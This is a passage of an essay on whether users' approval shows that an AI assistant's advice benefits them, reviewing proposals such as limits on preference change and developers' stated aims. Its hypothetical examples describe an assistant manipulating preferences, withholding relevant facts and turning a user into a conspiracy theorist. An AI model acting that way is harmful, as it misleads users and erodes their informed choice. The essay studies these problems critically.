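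A hedonist might reply that people who feel just as cheerful have lost nothing by this, so the researchers should also measure mood during ordinary days. A mixed result, such as the advised group having more money but fewer friends, would be harder to interpret, because the study would show what people exchanged but not whether it was a good exchange. The researchers should also state beforehand which results would count as benefit, since with twenty measures they could probably find one that favours moving. Because they wouldn't know who had moved because of the advice, they still couldn't say whether any particular person's approval was false.

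### Giving approval a smaller job

Few companies will run a two-year trial for every kind of advice. Some researchers would rather make AI systems depend less on approval.

Gabriel objected to relying on preferences because people with few opportunities may learn to want too little. This is a more serious problem for training than for a single survey. Suppose an assistant helps Jayamma fit her housework around her shifts but never mentions that the kiln pays men more. She might give it full marks every year, and a system trained on ratings like hers would learn to do the least for people with the lowest expectations. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe Gabriel's alternative as an explicitly moral standard, under which a system does what it ought to do, as defined by the individual or society. They find such principles hard to put into practice and propose a narrower requirement, that a system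 meet the standards appropriate to its role.

For a general assistant, they start from the idea of a good assistant, which does not assume that it knows what a person wants. When options are hard to compare, it helps the person make an informed choice rather than pretending to know which is better. It lets the person's values change through exploration and reflection, without manipulating them. The company could judge Ruth's conversation by this standard on the day it happened, by checking whether the assistant mentioned the rents and asked about her sister, and whether it recommended the job as though the answer were obvious.

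Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that much existing training already works this way, since raters usually judge whether a reply is helpful or harmless rather than say what they would want for themselves. But the company would still need to look at what happened later, because an assistant can follow every rule of good conversation while relying on rent figures three years out of date. People's standards for assistants can also adapt, as they did within five days in the study by Akbulut and colleagues. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want society to decide the standards collectively, but a society that had used assistants for ten years might demand less of them.

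Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, add that preferences don't show why people hold them. When someone puts her career before her relationships, the choice looks the same whether it comes from ambition or from social pressure. They want systems to represent values together with the reasons behind them, so that a developer could distinguish a change someone would endorse after deliberation from drift caused by pressure or manipulation. They acknowledge that the approach is mostly theoretical so far. They also argue that attempts to correct preferences, for example by asking what a person would want with full information, depend on normative judgments from outside her preferences. The study above also depends on such a judgment, because somebody has to decide that sleep and friends belong on the list.

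Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, would put limits on how a system may change people's preferences over time. They propose five:

- The system should not set a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values against one another.
- Looking back, she should not be too dissatisfied with how things went.
- Her preferences should not move too far or too fast from where they would otherwise have gone.
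- Her factual beliefs, where they affect what she wants, should not become less accurate.
- When the system is unsure what she wants, it should favour keeping her options open.

A system that satisfied only the requirement about looking back could still cause false approval, because Kanwal and Tran assess her dissatisfaction from the preferences she has at the end. Bob, whom a system had turned into a conspiracy theorist, would pass. The limit on change is there to prevent this. It adds up the gaps between her expected preferences with the system and her expected preferences under some baseline:

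Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

Here Δ(t) is the gap at time t and B is the largest total allowed. Suppose we score Ruth's preference for the city from 0 to 100. We would expect scores of 42, 45, 48 and 50 at the ends of four successive quarters without the assistant, and 48, 57, 64 and 70 with it. The gaps are 6, 12, 16 and 20, which add up to 54, so the assistant would have exceeded the limit if B were 40.

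The limit applies to the size of a change, whatever its cause, so it would treat a suggestion to join a choir like a weekly message about how dull Ruth's home town is. Because the formula compares expected preferences, changes in opposite directions can cancel out. An assistant equally likely to push Ruth 30 points towards the city or 30 points towards home would produce a gap of zero. The result also depends on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. If the baseline for Ruth were a friend who would have urged her to go, the assistant might seem to have had no influence.

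The requirements about beliefs and options are easier to apply. If Ruth expected a rent of £1,300 before the conversation and £900 after it, and the real figure was £1,400, the assistant made her less informed, however glad she is now. To keep her options open, the assistant might suggest that she let her flat instead of selling it. Avoiding conflict between her wants and her values is a weaker safeguard, because the contented prisoner has no such conflict left. Kanwal and Tran do not claim their limits are the only reasonable ones, and they leave the tolerances and the baseline for others to choose. They consider Carroll and colleagues' unambiguous desirability too conservative. They would demand more of systems with more influence, so an assistant that helps people buy televisions might need none of these limits.

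Sen and Nussbaum's work suggests also measuring what people are able to do. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, defines the value of a system by what it adds to people's lasting capabilities to flourish, compared with what they would have had without it. Ruan argues that choices are weaker evidence of welfare when AI systems help produce the wants they satisfy. In this framework, gains in one area can't compensate for falling below a critical threshold in another, so Ruth's higher salary would not make up for losing access to medical care. These thresholds are useful as a minimum, but above them capability measures are less informative, because people sometimes give up options for good reasons. A new parent, for example, has fewer free evenings, but that alone doesn't show that parenthood has harmed her.

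### What two developers say they aim for

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its AI model. It says that acceptable forms of reliance are those a person "would endorse on reflection", and gives the example of someone who asks for a piece of code and doesn't want to learn to write it herself. The model is meant to consider a user's long-term flourishing as well as her immediate interests, without being paternalistic.

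Endorsement on reflection is more demanding than a thumbs up, but the woman who prefers her AI companion to her friends has reflected and does endorse her reliance. Askell and colleagues also consider factors besides endorsement. They treat reliance differently if a person has said that she wants to improve her own abilities, which resembles a criterion written down beforehand, or if the model can reasonably infer that depending on it is not in her interest, which requires evidence other than her approval. When someone relies on the model for emotional support, they suggest that it provide this support while showing that it cares about her having other sources. They also appeal to shared ideas of what makes someone a good presence in another person's life, which treat flattery, manipulation and fostering isolation as corrosive and moralising as disrespectful. These are standards for a role,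 much as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend. They describe what Anthropic intends, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge that training may not achieve it.

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company wants its models to behave. *Our approach to the Model Spec* commits the company to optimising for users' benefit, and not for revenue or for time on its products that doesn't benefit them. This rules out some bad targets. But if OpenAI measured benefit by asking people like Ruth whether they were glad, the measure would have all the problems of her rating of 8 out of 10. OpenAI also says that people need to understand how and why AI treats them as it does, and to be able to question it. One way to act on this would be to tell users what an assistant emphasised and then ask for their rating again.

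### Is it paternalistic to look past approval?

A critic could object that these checks are an elaborate way of not believing people. For example, when Ruth says that her life is good, the company counts her friends to check whether she is right.

Part of the answer to the charge of paternalism is that the company is judging its own advice, and giving Ruth's rating less weight doesn't send her home or take away her job. But its conclusions will affect the next user. If it found that people who move end up with fewer friends and trained the assistant to talk people out of moving, it would be imposing its own view of how much friends matter compared with money. The charge would then be fair, particularly if the assistant played down the salaries.

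The company could use the same findings without overruling anyone. The assistant could tell the next person that people who moved on its advice earned more, that only half of them had someone nearby to call in an emergency, and that most were glad they went. She could then decide how much each fact matters. No earlier mover could have told her all this, because each knows only their own life. The order or tone in which the assistant gave the facts could still mislead her, so the company would have to check that too.

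Relying on approval alone would also be paternalistic, because a system trained on later approval steers people, without being asked, towards outcomes they will come to accept. Whichever evidence the company uses, it is choosing what to encourage and owes users an explanation of that choice.

It also has to apply the checks evenly. If it investigates contented people only when it already disapproves of how they live, it makes the mistake Barnes found in how people dismiss disabled people's testimony. It should look just as hard at users who regret moving, and at those who stayed at home and say they are glad.

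Suppose Ruth has seen her old list and knows how the assistant influenced her. She has turned down a real offer to go home, and she still prefers the city although she has fewer friends there. The company may go on telling other people that movers tend to have fewer friends, but it has no good reason to keep raising the subject with Ruth.
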